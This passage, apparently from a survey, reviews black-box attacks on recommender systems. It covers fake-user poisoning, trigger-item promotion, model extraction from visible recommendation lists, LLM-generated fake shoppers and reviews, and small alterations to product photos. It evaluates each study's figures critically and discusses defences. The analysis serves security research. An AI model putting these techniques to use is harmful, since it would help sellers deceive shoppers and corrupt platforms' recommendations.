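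Another of Xie and colleagues' experiments gives a rough estimate of how much less effective an attack is when the surrogate has the wrong architecture. They repeated RevAdv on MovieLens with LightGCN as the surrogate. Against LightGCN, this raised the hit ratio to 5.32%, compared with 4.91% for the matrix factorisation surrogate. Against matrix factorisation, the LightGCN surrogate reached 7.03% and the matrix factorisation surrogate 7.43%. In both cases, the wrong surrogate achieved about two-thirds of the increase that the right one did. The table with these results appears to contain some errors. Two of its figures for the extra step are identical to those from the other surrogate, and its no-attack figure for SimGCL is 2.42% instead of 1.52%.

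Xie and colleagues also offer a proof. If the target's parameters lie within a distance ε of the surrogate's, and the attack loss changes smoothly, then the loss on the target is at most

L_attack(θ*) + ε‖∇L_attack(θ*)‖ + Lε²/2

where ∇L_attack measures how steeply the loss changes with the parameters, and L limits how quickly that steepness can change. Minimising the worst nearby loss roughly minimises the first two terms.

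The weak point is the assumption that the target's parameters are close to the surrogate's. Applying the same rotation to every user and item vector leaves all the dot products unchanged, so two models can make identical recommendations with parameters that are far apart. If the two models' vectors have different numbers of dimensions, the distance isn't defined. The experiments limit the combined change to more than 9,000 vectors to ε = 0.05, and a second copy of the surrogate trained from a different random start would probably be further away than that. The method may work because it avoids fake profiles that depend on exact parameter values, but the proof doesn't show that it will work on an arbitrary target.

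The attacks also reach few additional people when the catalogue is large. On Amazon book data with 52,643 users and 91,599 books, BPR would have recommended a target book to about 61 people without an attack. With 526 fake accounts, RevAdv raised this number to 66, and the extra step raised it to 74.

### Promoting an easier item first

An attacker can also make a difficult item easier to promote by linking it to one that the intended audience would accept more readily. In 2025, Mao and colleagues introduced IndirectAD, which first looks for such an item, called the trigger item. The fake users then promote the trigger item and connect the target item to it, so that people who become likely to see the trigger also become likely to see the target.

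The attack has four steps:

1. The attacker trains a matrix factorisation surrogate on the available data.
2. For each candidate trigger, the attacker makes one small round of changes to promote it and measures how far the attack loss falls. The item with the largest fall becomes the trigger.
3. The attacker creates fake users with random histories and adds both the trigger and the target to each one.
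4. The attacker repeatedly trains the surrogate and adjusts the fake histories to reduce αL_target + (1 − α)L_trigger, putting the pair back if an adjustment removes it.

L_target and L_trigger are the attack losses for the two items. The default α of 0.5 gives them equal weight, and values from 0.1 to 0.9 worked about equally well.

Testing every book in the Amazon data as a trigger took 3.4 hours. Restricting the search to the 500 most popular took about eight minutes and kept 95% of the hit ratio. But when Mao and colleagues used a simpler rule, picking an item that the surrogate ranked higher for the intended audience than for other people, the attack kept only a third to two-thirds of its hit ratio at an attack size of 0.1%.

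The IndirectAD paper designs fake users using half of each dataset's users, then tests them on models trained on all the users. It presents this as a stand-in for outdated data, although the split is by user, not by date. The target recommenders were matrix factorisation, ItemAE and Mult-VAE. The table shows the hit ratio among the users the attacker wanted to reach, without an attack and with IndirectAD.

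| HR@20 (Mao and colleagues) | Fake users | Matrix factorisation | ItemAE | Mult-VAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Books, 0.1% | 10 | 0 → 1.14% | 0 → 0.76% | 0 → 0.76% |
| Amazon Books, 0.05% | 5 | 0 → 0.38% | 0 → 0.10% | 0 → 0.48% |
| Amazon Arts, 0.1% | 9 | 0.01% → 0.73% | 0.01% → 0.11% | 0.05% → 0.78% |
| Amazon Arts, 0.05% | 4 | 0.01% → 0.03% | 0.02% → 0.02% | 0.08% → 0.17% |
| Steam, 0.1% | 15 | 0 → 0.83% | 0 → 0.94% | 0 → 0.94% |
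| Steam, 0.05% | 7 | 0 → 0.83% | 0 → 0.24% | 0 → 0.12% |
| MovieLens-1M, 0.1% | 3 | 5.36% → 6.51% | 5.78% → 6.20% | 6.41% → 6.72% |
| MovieLens-1M, 0.05% | 1 | 5.82% → 6.20% | 5.57% → 5.99% | 7.04% → 7.25% |

IndirectAD usually transferred well at 0.1%, and in several cases it did better on an autoencoder than on a model of the same type as the surrogate. Mao and colleagues think this is because the attack changes which items appear together in the data, and all three models learn from that. But it transferred poorly to ItemAE on the Arts data, where the hit ratio was 0.11%, compared with 0.73% for matrix factorisation.

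### How many people IndirectAD reached

The most impressive result is on Amazon Books, where ten fake users raised the hit ratio from zero to 1.1429%. Mao and colleagues don't say how many people this was, but every Books figure in their main results is a whole multiple of 1/1,050, and 1.1429% is 12/1,050. This suggests that the attacker was targeting a group of 1,050 people and that 12 of them saw the book. This inference fits the paper's description of the audience as one of ten clusters of users with similar histories.

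By the same reasoning, the attack with five fake users reached four people through matrix factorisation, one through ItemAE and five through Mult-VAE. The Steam figures are consistent with a group of 847 people, in which 15 fake users reached seven or eight. People outside these groups may also have seen the target items, but the hit ratios don't count them.

With numbers this small, one or two people can change how the models compare. On MovieLens, the hit ratio without an attack differed by up to 0.63 percentage points between the two sets of runs, although attack size can't affect an unattacked model. Only one of the six increases on MovieLens is larger than that.

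The comparison with direct promotion also depends on the run. In the main results, Tang and colleagues' direct attack reached at most one person in any test on Books or Steam. Mao and colleagues later repeated the Books test on matrix factorisation several times, with randomly chosen people as the audience. At an attack size of 0.1%, the direct attack had a hit ratio of 0.31% and IndirectAD had 0.74%. At 0.05%, the ratios were 0.15% and 0.19%, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. IndirectAD therefore seems roughly twice as effective as direct promotion at the larger size, a much smaller advantage than the direct attack's near-zero main results suggest.

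Mao and colleagues say that earlier attacks typically needed fake users equal to at least 1% of the user base. That isn't a firm minimum, since Fang and colleagues' fully informed attacker used only 0.3% to get a target item into the top tens of 6.4% of Yelp users. IndirectAD's contribution is to show some effect with an even smaller share of fake users and no knowledge of the model. However, most of the intended audience still had little chance of seeing the target book. In repeated tests on a cluster of similar readers, its average position after the attack was about 19,700th out of 20,679.

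Putting the same two items in every fake history also makes the fake users easier to detect. Mao and colleagues scored each user by how often the items in their history appear together across the dataset. The score ranked a random fake user as more suspicious than a random genuine one 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Including the pair in only 30% of the fake histories reduced this to 61% but also lowered the hit ratio from 0.74% to 0.40%.

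An older detector scored at most 22% on the same measure, which Mao and colleagues describe as extremely low. But a score that far below 50% means the detector usually rates fake users as less suspicious than genuine ones, so a defender who noticed this could reverse the ranking and be right at least 78% of the time.

### Does the link survive in a model that generates item codes?

Matrix factorisation and both autoencoders score every item. *AlignPoison* tested attacks on a recommender that is built around a small language model and instead generates item codes, as Kuaishou's newer models do. Its most useful experiment on transfer needs no surrogate.

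The researchers added fake histories equal to 1% of the training data. Each history consisted of randomly chosen items followed by an unpopular target. In Amazon's industrial and scientific category, this raised the target's top-ten hit ratio by only 0.1 percentage points. When they put a popular item just before the target, the hit ratio rose by 43.3 points instead. The same change increased the gain from zero to 33.5 points in the office products category, and from 1.3 to 9.8 points on a set of short videos.

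These increases aren't comparable with IndirectAD's, because the test covers only users whose most recent choice was the popular item. But they support Mao and colleagues' explanation. A link between two items works on a model with a very different design, as long as the fake histories make the link clear.

More elaborate optimisation transferred less well. The researchers adapted DDSP, an attack designed for earlier recommenders that learn from the order of choices, to choose the items before the popular one. It did worse than random choice in four of six tests and beat it by less than one point in the other two. The adaptation may have weakened DDSP, but the result suggests that attackers cannot assume a method optimised for one design will beat a simple one on another.

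### What real systems contain that the tests leave out

In all these experiments, a single model chooses from the whole catalogue, but large services often divide the work. *A Comprehensive Survey on Retrieval Methods in Recommender Systems* (2024) explains that a retrieval stage reduces a pool of perhaps millions of items to hundreds or thousands, and a ranking stage then puts those in order. The retrieval stage has to be fast, so it can't use the complex combinations of features that a ranking model can.

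An attack on such a system has to succeed twice. For a target item T,

hit ratio = share of users for whom retrieval selects T × share of those users for whom ranking puts T in the top K

If retrieval selects T for 20% of users and ranking puts it in the top ten for 5% of them, the hit ratio is 1%. An attack that triples the share of users for whom T is retrieved triples the hit ratio only if ranking still puts T in the top ten for 5% of them. That percentage may well fall, because the additional users are probably less interested in T, and the ranking model may use facts such as price that fake clicks don't change. But if both stages learn from the same poisoned clicks, one set of fake users could influence both. A surrogate that combines the two stages could show which effect is larger, but none of the attacks in this section uses one.

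Attackers may not have to guess whether a service works this way, because some companies publish their designs. Autodesk's 2026 paper, for example, discloses that the company's recommender has two stages and doesn't learn separate item vectors, so an attacker who read it would know that matrix factorisation is a poor surrogate.

A company's published design can be detailed enough to build a similar model from. *AlignPoison* based its target on the published design of OneRec, a generative recommender used on major short-video platforms, and on MiniOneRec, an open-source framework for building similar models. All the target's components were public, including the language model. The target shares OneRec's general design but not its training data or learned parameters, and a company can change its system after publishing a description. When *AlignPoison* replaced the language model with another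 of similar size, the attack's increase in the top-ten hit ratio on short videos fell from 23.2 to 18.7 points, so the choice of language model made some difference.

Public components can also give an attacker an exact copy of part of the target. *C3H* (2026) attacks recommenders that use a large language model to read items' text and images. Its surrogate consists of public encoders, the networks that turn text and images into vectors. The researchers hypothesize that companies use these encoders unchanged and train only small additional parts, so an attack designed on the public versions should transfer. If a company retrains the encoders or uses private ones, the attacker has only an approximation.

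## Learning about the system from its own recommendations

An attacker doesn't always need interaction data to train a surrogate, because a service's recommendations reveal something about the private data used to compute them. For example, a shop that lists "Customers who viewed this item also viewed" on a product page is publishing a summary of its customers' browsing.

Researchers have used visible recommendations to estimate which items a recommender places close together, to train a copy of the whole model, and to check whether fake users have had any effect. These uses require very different numbers of queries, and one influential paper counts queries in a way that makes the total look small.

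### Which items the system treats as similar

Reverse Attack (Zhang et al., 2021) starts with no interaction data and collects recommendations in one of two ways, depending on what the site displays.

If the site shows related items next to each product, the attacker takes a random walk through them. The attacker starts at a random item, records its related items in order, moves to one of them and repeats. The chance of moving to the item in position k is proportional to e^(−λk). With λ = 0.5, the attacker is 90 times as likely to move to the first item as to the tenth, while with λ = 0.001 the two are almost equally likely.

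If the site shows only personalised lists, the attacker rates random items from their accounts and records what the site recommends to each account. These lists are harder to interpret because each one reflects everything the account has rated.

The surrogate then gives every item a vector of 128 numbers and adjusts the vectors to fit the lists. Suppose item j is in position k on the list for item i, and item n is not on the list. If d is the distance between two vectors, training penalises the surrogate unless

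d(i, n)² − d(i, j)² ≥ m + log(|M|/k)

where m is a fixed margin and |M| is the number of items collected. With 10,000 items, the required gap is m + 9.2 for the first item on the list and m + 6.9 for the tenth, so higher-ranked items end up closer to i. Another term in the loss increases the cosine similarity of listed items, because some recommenders compare angles instead of distances.

For personalised lists, the loss weights each pair by the account's rating minus the midpoint of the scale. On MovieLens, where ratings run from 0.5 to 5, a top rating gives a weight of +2.25 and a bottom rating gives −2.25. Films the account rated badly therefore move away from the films the site recommended to it.

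To test the surrogate, Zhang and colleagues trained five recommenders on MovieLens-1M and compared their item similarities with the surrogate's. The correlations were between 0.48 and 0.68, so the surrogate captured the similarities only moderately well. Combining distances and angles did help, since using only one of them gave correlations between 0.19 and 0.57.

The surrogate was better at reproducing lists. Zhang and colleagues tested nine recommendation algorithms on nine datasets covering films, books, music, social networks and academic citations. In all 81 combinations, the surrogate's top ten matched between 70% and 95% of the recommender's own. They also sampled recommendations from live sites, where the match ranged from 74% for a sample of Amazon's whole catalogue to 97% for Airbnb listings in Manhattan. The Amazon sample covered only 0.014% of the catalogue. The researchers tested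 the surrogate on items from the collected data, and it had probably trained on many of the same lists, so the scores are weak evidence of how well it would do on items whose pages the attacker hasn't seen.

### From similar items to fake users

Reverse Attack next calculates how the item vectors would have to move to bring the target items close to other items. It converts this movement into a list of item pairs that should occur together more often, and fills the fake histories with these pairs and some popular items. It chooses these links by optimisation, whereas the attacker in the toy shop linked T to A because A was popular.

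Zhang and colleagues ran all their attacks offline. Their hit ratio is the share of top-ten places that target items occupy, so it isn't comparable with the hit ratios in most other studies. The table compares Reverse Attack with some competing attacks.

| Share of top-ten places (Zhang and colleagues) | 0.1% fake users | 1% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item-based, MovieLens-20M: random attack | 1.3% | 2.3% | 8.8% |
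| Item-based, MovieLens-20M: Reverse Attack | 4.4% | 11.7% | 38.5% |
| Matrix factorisation, Amazon music: bandwagon attack | 0.8% | 1.3% | 20.0% |
| Matrix factorisation, Amazon music: Li and colleagues' stronger attack | 2.1% | 7.7% | 47.8% |
| Matrix factorisation, Amazon music: Reverse Attack | 1.7% | 4.3% | 35.9% |
| NCF, MovieLens-1M: random attack | 0.5% | 0.6% | 3.7% |
| NCF, MovieLens-1M: Reverse Attack | 0.9% | 1.2% | 30.0% |

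The attack's effect depended heavily on the recommender. With 1% fake users, target items took 11% to 16% of the places in the recommendation lists of item-based and graph-based recommenders, but only 1% to 5% in those of matrix factorisation and neural ones. The attack may have worked so well on the item-based recommender, which compares items directly, because the surrogate is a model of item similarity. The main promotion results cover only 20 of the 81 combinations of algorithm and dataset.

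Zhang and colleagues' results contradict their claim that Reverse Attack outperformed attacks that relied on full knowledge of the algorithm and the data. They tested only two such attacks, both designed by Li and colleagues for matrix factorisation, and in 29 of 30 comparisons at least one of them did better than Reverse Attack. Reverse Attack did beat simpler methods that used item statistics, usually by a wide margin. The study is good evidence that recommendations can replace some of the data an attacker lacks, but not that an attacker does better without that data.

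The number of queries was also large. The researchers collected 100,000 trails of personalised recommendations for each dataset and algorithm, and the paper describes each trail as the record of one fake user. Taken literally, this means 100,000 observing accounts on MovieLens-100k, which has 943 genuine users. The attack sizes in the table don't include these accounts. In a separate test, the surrogate's accuracy levelled off within 15,000 trails, which suggests that the attacker could have used fewer.

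### Copying the model without its data

An attacker can also try to build a model that gives the same answers as the target recommender to any input, which researchers call model extraction or model stealing. *Black-Box Attacks on Sequential Recommenders via Data-Free Model Extraction* (Yue, He and colleagues, 2021) applies this to recommenders that predict a user's next choice from the order of earlier ones. The attacker has no training data or popularity figures but can submit a history of items and see the top 100 recommendations. In the main tests, the attacker also knows the model's architecture.

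The attacker has to invent the histories, and choosing every item at random wouldn't reflect how real people choose. Yue and colleagues instead start with one random item, ask for recommendations, add one of them to the history and repeat. This makes the history more like the sequences the recommender was trained on.

The copy then trains on the histories and the lists. Its loss adds a penalty when an item on a list does not score far enough above the next one. For MovieLens-1M, the required gap is 0.75, so if the copy scores the first item 2.0 and the second 1.8, the penalty is 1.8 − 2.0 + 0.75 = 0.55. The loss also adds a penalty when a listed item does not score far enough above a random unlisted one.

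Yue and colleagues measured agreement, the share of the original's top ten recommendations that also appears in the copy's. Agreement averaged 45% for copies trained on random histories and 57% for those trained on the steered histories. It was generally lower for sparse data, and it rose when the researchers removed rarely reviewed products and infrequent reviewers from the Amazon beauty data.

A copy can recommend well without closely matching the original. On MovieLens-1M, one recommender ranked the user's actual next film in its top ten 80.6% of the time. A copy trained on random histories did so 79.4% of the time, but shared less than half of the original's top-ten recommendations.

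The budget was 5,000 histories, regardless of how many lists each one produced. The attacker receives a new list after adding each item, and the histories were up to 200 items long for MovieLens-1M and 50 for the other datasets. If each list counts as a query, the budget was up to a million queries for MovieLens-1M and 250,000 for the others. MovieLens-1M contains about a million ratings, so the attacker saw roughly one list for every rating in the hidden data. More histories improved the copy quickly at first, but the gains eventually became marginal.

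### A little data and a few lists

In *Model Stealing Attack against Recommender System*, Zhu, Fan and colleagues (2023) consider such large numbers of queries unrealistic. Their attacker has 10% of the target's interaction data and requests one recommendation list for each user in that data. Some versions of the attack also use auxiliary data about other users' choices among the same items. A rival shop might have such data.

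The attacker first trains a copy on the 10% and then adjusts it to match the recommendation lists. To use the auxiliary data, the attacker trains a separate model on it and combines that model's item vectors with the copy's, using a small neural network to weight each.

The table shows how closely the copy's recommendations agree with the original's. LMF is a form of matrix factorisation that predicts the probability of a click, and Ta-feng is a dataset of grocery purchases.

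| Agreement (Zhu and colleagues) | 10% of data | With lists | With auxiliary data | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M, BPR | 50% | 51% | 63% | 65% |
| MovieLens-1M, NCF | 36% | 36% | 44% | 44% |
| MovieLens-1M, LMF | 27% | 29% | 53% | 56% |
| Ta-feng, BPR | 47% | 48% | 51% | 51% |
| Ta-feng, NCF | 65% | 75% | 65% | 77% |
| Ta-feng, LMF | 45% | 80% | 55% | 80% |
| Steam, BPR | 78% | 93% | 90% | 95% |
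| Steam, NCF | 85% | 98% | 89% | 98% |
| Steam, LMF | 2% | 25% | 68% | 96% |

On MovieLens-1M, the lists added at most about one percentage point. Zhu and colleagues suggest that this dataset has so many interactions per user that 10% of it contains most of what the lists could add. On Steam, where the data is sparser, the lists added 13 to 23 points. Visible recommendations may therefore help attackers most when their data is sparse.

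The very high agreement on Steam may be partly because the recommender there was easy to copy. Yue and colleagues' method did badly in most of these tests, with 5% agreement against BPR on MovieLens-1M, but it reached 87% against NCF on Steam. This suggests that the Steam recommender showed nearly everyone the same popular games, which even a poor copy would recommend.

The attacker also needs to see the recommendations of every user in the 10%, while an ordinary customer sees only their own. Zhu and colleagues suggest that these users' data could come from a public release or stolen accounts, but a public release wouldn't let the attacker view their recommendations. The researchers were also generous with auxiliary data, splitting each dataset in half and giving the attacker up to one full half. Smaller amounts still improved the copy, as did data that shared only some of the target's items.

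### Using the order of the list

Yue and colleagues' loss treats the gap between first and second place the same as the gap between 50th and 51st. *A Cognitive Distribution and Behavior-Consistent Framework for Black-Box Attacks on Recommender Systems* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives each position its own weight. The item in position j gets a value of 0.97^(j−1), which a formula then converts into a probability. The first item's probability is 1.6 times the tenth's and 6.7 times the hundredth's. The copy learns to match these probabilities as well as the order.

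The table shows agreement on the top ten. NARM is a recurrent neural network, which reads a history one item at a time, while SASRec and BERT4Rec are transformers, the type of network used in modern language models.

| Top-ten agreement | Random histories (Yue and colleagues) | Steered histories (Yue and colleagues) | Position weights (Zhang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M, NARM | 60.5% | 74.7% | 75.7% |
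| MovieLens-1M, SASRec | 51.6% | 66.2% | 72.4% |
| MovieLens-1M, BERT4Rec | 48.8% | 59.3% | 63.1% |
| Steam, NARM | 64.2% | 72.2% | 76.3% |
| Steam, SASRec | 55.6% | 70.2% | 78.2% |
| Steam, BERT4Rec | 49.0% | 66.7% | 72.1% |
| Amazon beauty, NARM | 51.1% | 42.5% | 46.8% |
| Amazon beauty, SASRec | 21.3% | 35.7% | 43.3% |
| Amazon beauty, BERT4Rec | 4.3% | 29.1% | 36.2% |

The new method has higher agreement than the steered histories in every row, although random histories did better than both against NARM on the beauty data. Some of its advantage may come from differences between the targets, because each team trained its own. The 2026 paper also appears to reuse several of Yue and colleagues' published figures instead of testing their method on the new targets. One seems to be mistyped, with the older method's agreement for BERT4Rec on Steam given as 60.7% instead of 66.7%, which doubles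 the apparent improvement.

The 2026 paper justifies the weights by saying that people pay most attention to the top of a list. The results don't fit this explanation well. The best value the researchers tried, 0.97, makes the weights fall slowly, and values that put more emphasis on the top of the list, such as 0.7, gave lower agreement. The weights may help simply because they give the copy more information about the original's ranking.

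The paper doesn't report how many queries the attack used. It also assumes that the attacker has no training data, yet it uses "historical logs" to find items that people often choose together. The attacker would need to get that information elsewhere, such as from related-items lists.

### Why a close copy may not help with poisoning

The success rates of 93% to 98% reported for the 2026 framework are for profile pollution, in which the attacker adds items to a real person's history. This changes that person's recommendations without retraining the model. Data poisoning, in which the attacker adds fake users, is harder because it has to change what the model learns.

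Yue and colleagues tested both. They scored each target item by its position among 101 items, with 1 for first place, 0.5 for third and 0 for anything below tenth. In pollution attacks against NARM, those designed on the copy achieved 95% of the performance of those designed on the original model on MovieLens-1M, 66% on Steam and 56% on the beauty data. Even here, agreement predicted attack performance imperfectly, since it was almost as high on Steam as on MovieLens-1M.

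For poisoning, Yue and colleagues added fake users equal to 1% of the genuine ones and promoted 25 items at once. Basing the attack on the original model instead of the copy made little difference. They suggest that the weak point may be how the attack generates fake histories, not how closely the copy matches the original. On the beauty data, the promoted items' average score rose from 0.066 to 0.240. The scores of unpopular items rose by more than 1,000% on average across the datasets. But on MovieLens-1M and Steam, those items still scored at most 0.032 after the attack, below the 0.045 that a random order would give them.

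Even a perfect copy of a system's recommendations can be a poor guide to poisoning it, because the lists don't show how many clicks they are based on. In the toy shop, three fake users were enough to lift T past B. The attacker would need 2,001 in a larger shop where A had 4,000 clicks and B had 2,000, again with all of B's clicks coming from people who clicked A. The similarity of A and B is 0.71 in both shops, and both recommend B to people who have clicked only A, so the attacker couldn't tell the shops apart from their recommendations.

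Some services explain their recommendations as well as listing them. *The Dark Side of Explanations* (2023) describes an attacker who uses counterfactual explanations, which identify changes to a user's history that would change the recommendations. These explanations reveal which interactions matter to the model, which is closer to what a poisoner needs to know than a list alone. However, the attacker in the paper can request an explanation for any user-item pair, which is far more access than an ordinary customer would have.

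### Scoring an attack by its effect

An attacker can also learn by trial and error without a surrogate. *PoisonRec* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2020) uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and gradually favours those that earn higher rewards. The program builds fake histories item by item, adds them to the recommender's data, and receives a reward based on how often the recommender then displays the target items.

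The program may have thousands of items to choose from at each step, so Song and colleagues organise them as a binary tree. With 8,192 items, the program makes 13 choices between two branches instead of one choice among all the items. They tested PoisonRec on eight recommendation algorithms and four datasets and report that it performed well against various recommenders. Because the method relies only on the reward, the same program can attack different recommender designs.

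The drawback is that the attacker has to see the reward. The Reverse Attack paper argues that PoisonRec requires knowing how often the service recommended certain items over some period, which attackers can rarely find out. A seller can see a product's sales, but those also depend on price and advertising.

An attacker can estimate the target item's exposure from a sample, as CopyAttack did by checking the recommendations shown to 50 accounts. But a sample that small gives a noisy reward. If 1% of users see the item, there is a 61% chance that none of 50 randomly chosen accounts will be shown it. If an attack doubles the item's exposure to 2%, that chance is still 36%. The attacker often couldn't tell a successful attempt from a failed one, and would have to repeat the test many times, waiting each time for the service to update its model.

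This matters because reinforcement learning usually needs a lot of feedback. Cheng and colleagues list low data efficiency and unstable learning among its weaknesses. Yue and colleagues tested a simple reinforcement learning attack, and in their poisoning test it sometimes made the target items less visible than before. That attack was much simpler than PoisonRec, so the result doesn't show that PoisonRec would fail in the same way.

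Another option is to practise on a local simulator, as LOKI does. Its developers, Zhang and colleagues, cite restricted access and the resources needed for training as obstacles to attacking real systems. With a simulator, the attacker no longer needs to observe exposure on the real system but does need data, and LOKI's attacker had every user's full history.

### When the service limits queries

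A service can limit how many recommendations each visitor sees, or investigate visitors who request unusually many. Yue and colleagues argue that their steered histories would be hard to detect because they resemble real behaviour, but they didn't test this with a detector. The claim is more plausible for MovieLens-1M than for the beauty data. The average MovieLens-1M user has 166 interactions, so a history of 200 isn't unusual. In the beauty data, the average user has nine interactions, while the generated histories have 50.

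Zhang and colleagues report that no site blocked them while they collected recommendations for Reverse Attack. They followed the sites' published crawler rules where these existed, and gathered at most 50,000 items from any one sample. Their experience is evidence that an outsider can read many public recommendation lists, but it doesn't show that a service would answer a million personalised queries.

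They also argue that an attacker could use fewer queries by concentrating on a single category. In one test, 100 fake users gave the target items 43% of the top-ten places in a blues music category with 6,772 users. The researchers still collected 100,000 trails to train the surrogate, so the test shows that fewer fake users can be enough in a small category but doesn't show whether fewer queries would be.

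A service can also make its recommendations less informative. Zhu and colleagues replaced 5 to 25 of the 50 items in each list with random choices from the 100 most popular items. This lowered the copies' agreement with the original but also made the recommendations worse for genuine users. The drop in agreement probably overstates the protection. If half of each list is random, even a perfect copy of the underlying model would match only a little over half of the list. The attacker could still use that copy to design fake users.

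## Item titles, descriptions and images

An attacker can use the titles, descriptions and images that a shop publishes to infer how items relate to each other. For instance, two films with the same director probably share an audience, which helps the attacker choose what a fake user should watch. A seller can also attack by changing the text and images on an item's page, because many recommenders take them as input and the shop lets the seller edit that page.

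Whether an edit changes any recommendations depends on where the recommender gets its item vectors. In plain matrix factorisation, training learns item T's vector from clicks, so T's title has no effect. A recommender that reads text can calculate the vector from the title instead:

score(u, T) = xᵤ · g(title of T)

The network g turns text into a vector. Suppose a user's vector is (2, −1) and the tenth item on the user's list scores 1.5. The title of item T gives the vector (0.2, 0.6), so T scores 2 × 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.2. If a new title gives the vector (1, 0.4), T scores 1.6 and enters the top ten.

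The seller in this example needs no fake users, because the edit changes T's vector without any new clicks. The seller also needs no interaction data, because the service has already learned the user's vector from its own data. It is hard to know which edits will move T's vector in a useful direction. Attackers have tried to find out by watching how the recommendations change, by imitating popular items and by practising on a surrogate.

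### Public facts as a guide for fake users

*Knowledge-enhanced Black-box Attacks for Recommendations* (Chen, Fan and colleagues, 2022) presents KGAttack, which uses a knowledge graph, a network of public facts such as "James Cameron directed Avatar". The attacker has no interaction data and doesn't know the model, but can see what the service recommends to 50 accounts.

A learning program builds each fake profile one item at a time, starting with the target. At each step, it picks an item already in the profile and adds another that is connected to it in the graph. For example, a film can be connected to other films through its director. Book-Crossing has 306,776 books, but the program chooses from only 50 at each step. After every three profiles, it checks how many of the 50 accounts now see the target and adjusts its choices. It creates 75 fake users, with about 16 items each on the film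 and book datasets and four on the music dataset.

The table shows results against PinSage, a recommender that computes vectors from the network of users and items and can handle new users without retraining. PoisonRec is the earlier attack that learns only from feedback.

| HR@20 (Chen and colleagues) | MovieLens-1M | Book-Crossing | Last.FM music |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0% | 19.1% | 19.3% |
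| Target plus random items | 46.4% | 70.6% | 24.2% |
| Target plus items near it in the graph | 39.8% | 86.2% | 28.2% |
| PoisonRec, without the graph | 61.0% | 93.0% | 44.2% |
| KGAttack | 67.2% | 93.4% | 45.2% |

An attacker without feedback gained 16 percentage points on Book-Crossing and four on Last.FM by choosing items from the graph instead of at random, but lost seven on MovieLens. The average MovieLens film has 298 neighbours within two links, so being a neighbour may not be very informative. For an attacker with feedback, KGAttack beat PoisonRec by six points on MovieLens and by at most one on the other datasets. Public facts therefore seem most useful as a substitute for feedback, and only when the graph is informative. In another test, with retraining, the graph helped most against KGCN, a recommender that uses the same knowledge graph.

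The hit ratios look very high because Chen and colleagues, like CopyAttack's developers, ranked each target against only 100 randomly chosen items. On Book-Crossing and Last.FM, the hit ratios without an attack are about what random ranking would give. A book ranked 15,000th in the full catalogue would rank below only about five of the 100 random books, so it would nearly always count as a hit. KGAttack lifted obscure books above most of the catalogue, but this doesn't show that 93% of readers would have seen them.

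### Fake customers written by a language model

An attacker can also ask a language model what a likely buyer of the target item would choose. *LLM-Based User Simulation for Low-Knowledge Shilling Attacks on Recommender Systems* (Gu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents such an attack, called Agent4SR. The attacker knows items' titles and categories and sees whatever the service displays to the fake accounts, but has no ratings and gets no feedback on whether the attack is working.

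The language model, GPT-4o-mini, starts from the target item's title and generates a profile of someone who would want the item, including their age, occupation and interests. It then checks whether that person would like the item, and selects a varied group from these profiles. Each simulated user browses batches of products, then picks, rates and reviews some of them, with a memory of earlier ratings and reviews to keep the behaviour consistent. The reviews also mention features that the product shares with the target. If the target is a computer screen, for example, a review of a game controller might praise it as an immersive peripheral. This is meant to make a recommender that uses review text connect the two products.

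Gu and colleagues added fake users to three small Amazon datasets, equal in number to 5% of the genuine users. The table compares Agent4SR with the best of the simpler attacks, some of which use average ratings or popularity figures that Agent4SR's attacker doesn't have. NMF is a form of matrix factorisation, and NeuNMF is a related neural model. The other two recommenders also use reviews, and differ in when they combine them with the ratings.

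| HR@10, best simpler attack → Agent4SR (Gu and colleagues) | Books, 3,569 items | Car products, 3,090 items | Pet supplies, 522 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| NMF | 18.86% → 18.91% | 3.20% → 6.18% | 11.60% → 9.34% |
| NeuNMF | 4.38% → 5.48% | 1.42% → 2.25% | 15.75% → 18.85% |
| Reads reviews, combined early | 0.74% → 1.12% | 0.28% → 0.32% | 2.32% → 2.69% |
| Reads reviews, combined late | 0.57% → 0.63% | 0.33% → 0.31% | 2.05% → 2.10% |

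Agent4SR came out ahead in 10 of the 12 comparisons, though often only slightly. It used less information, so a language model's general knowledge can replace some of the statistics that older attacks needed. Gu and colleagues suggest that it did especially well on books because the model has more general knowledge of them.

The results are much weaker against the recommenders that read reviews, even though the reviews are the attack's main novelty. A random order would put any given car product in the top ten for 0.32% of users, and Agent4SR did about the same. The paper gives no hit ratios without an attack, so it's unclear whether the attack helped on car products at all. The reviews did seem to matter on books. When Gu and colleagues removed them from the attack on the early-combining recommender, the hit ratio fell from 1.12% to 0.72%, or from about 39 users to 25.

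The simulated service showed popular items more often, so the fake users probably chose many of them without the attacker knowing which items were popular. A real service might show quite different items to a new account. Two detectors were worse at finding Agent4SR's accounts than those of the other attacks, but Gu and colleagues didn't test whether a service could recognise the reviews as machine-written.

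### Changing a picture without gradients

Agent4SR and KGAttack both need fake users to change what the recommender learns. In *A Black-Box Attack Model for Visually-Aware Recommender Systems*, Cohen, Sar Shalom and colleagues (2021) instead altered the target item's photo, without changing the click data. The alterations were meant to be too small for shoppers to notice. The attacker still opens a few mock accounts, but uses them to observe recommendations.

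The recommenders in this study use a public image network, ResNet, to turn each photo into 2,048 numbers, or features, and learn from clicks how those features relate to each user's taste. Training the recommender doesn't change ResNet, so the attacker can run an exact copy of that part of the system.

To alter the photo usefully, the attacker needs the gradient, which shows how a small change in each pixel would affect the item's score. If p stands for the pixels, f for the features and s for the score, the gradient splits into two parts:

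∂s/∂p = ∂s/∂f × ∂f/∂p

The attacker can use the copy of ResNet to calculate ∂f/∂p, the effect of pixels on features. The effect of features on the score, ∂s/∂f, depends on the hidden recommender, so the attacker estimates it by uploading slightly altered versions of the photo and recording how the score changes each time.

Suppose there were only two features. One altered photo raises them by 0.02 and 0.01, and the score rises by 0.05. Another raises the first by 0.01 and lowers the second by 0.01, and the score rises by 0.01. If a and b are the effects of the two features, then 0.02a + 0.01b = 0.05 and 0.01a − 0.01b = 0.01, so a = 2 and b = 1.

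With 2,048 features, an exact solution takes 2,048 altered photos. Cohen and colleagues used only 32 in their main test and chose the smallest effects that fitted the results. This worked better than the exact solution, which fitted one random set of photos too closely and failed to raise the hit ratio when used in attacks.

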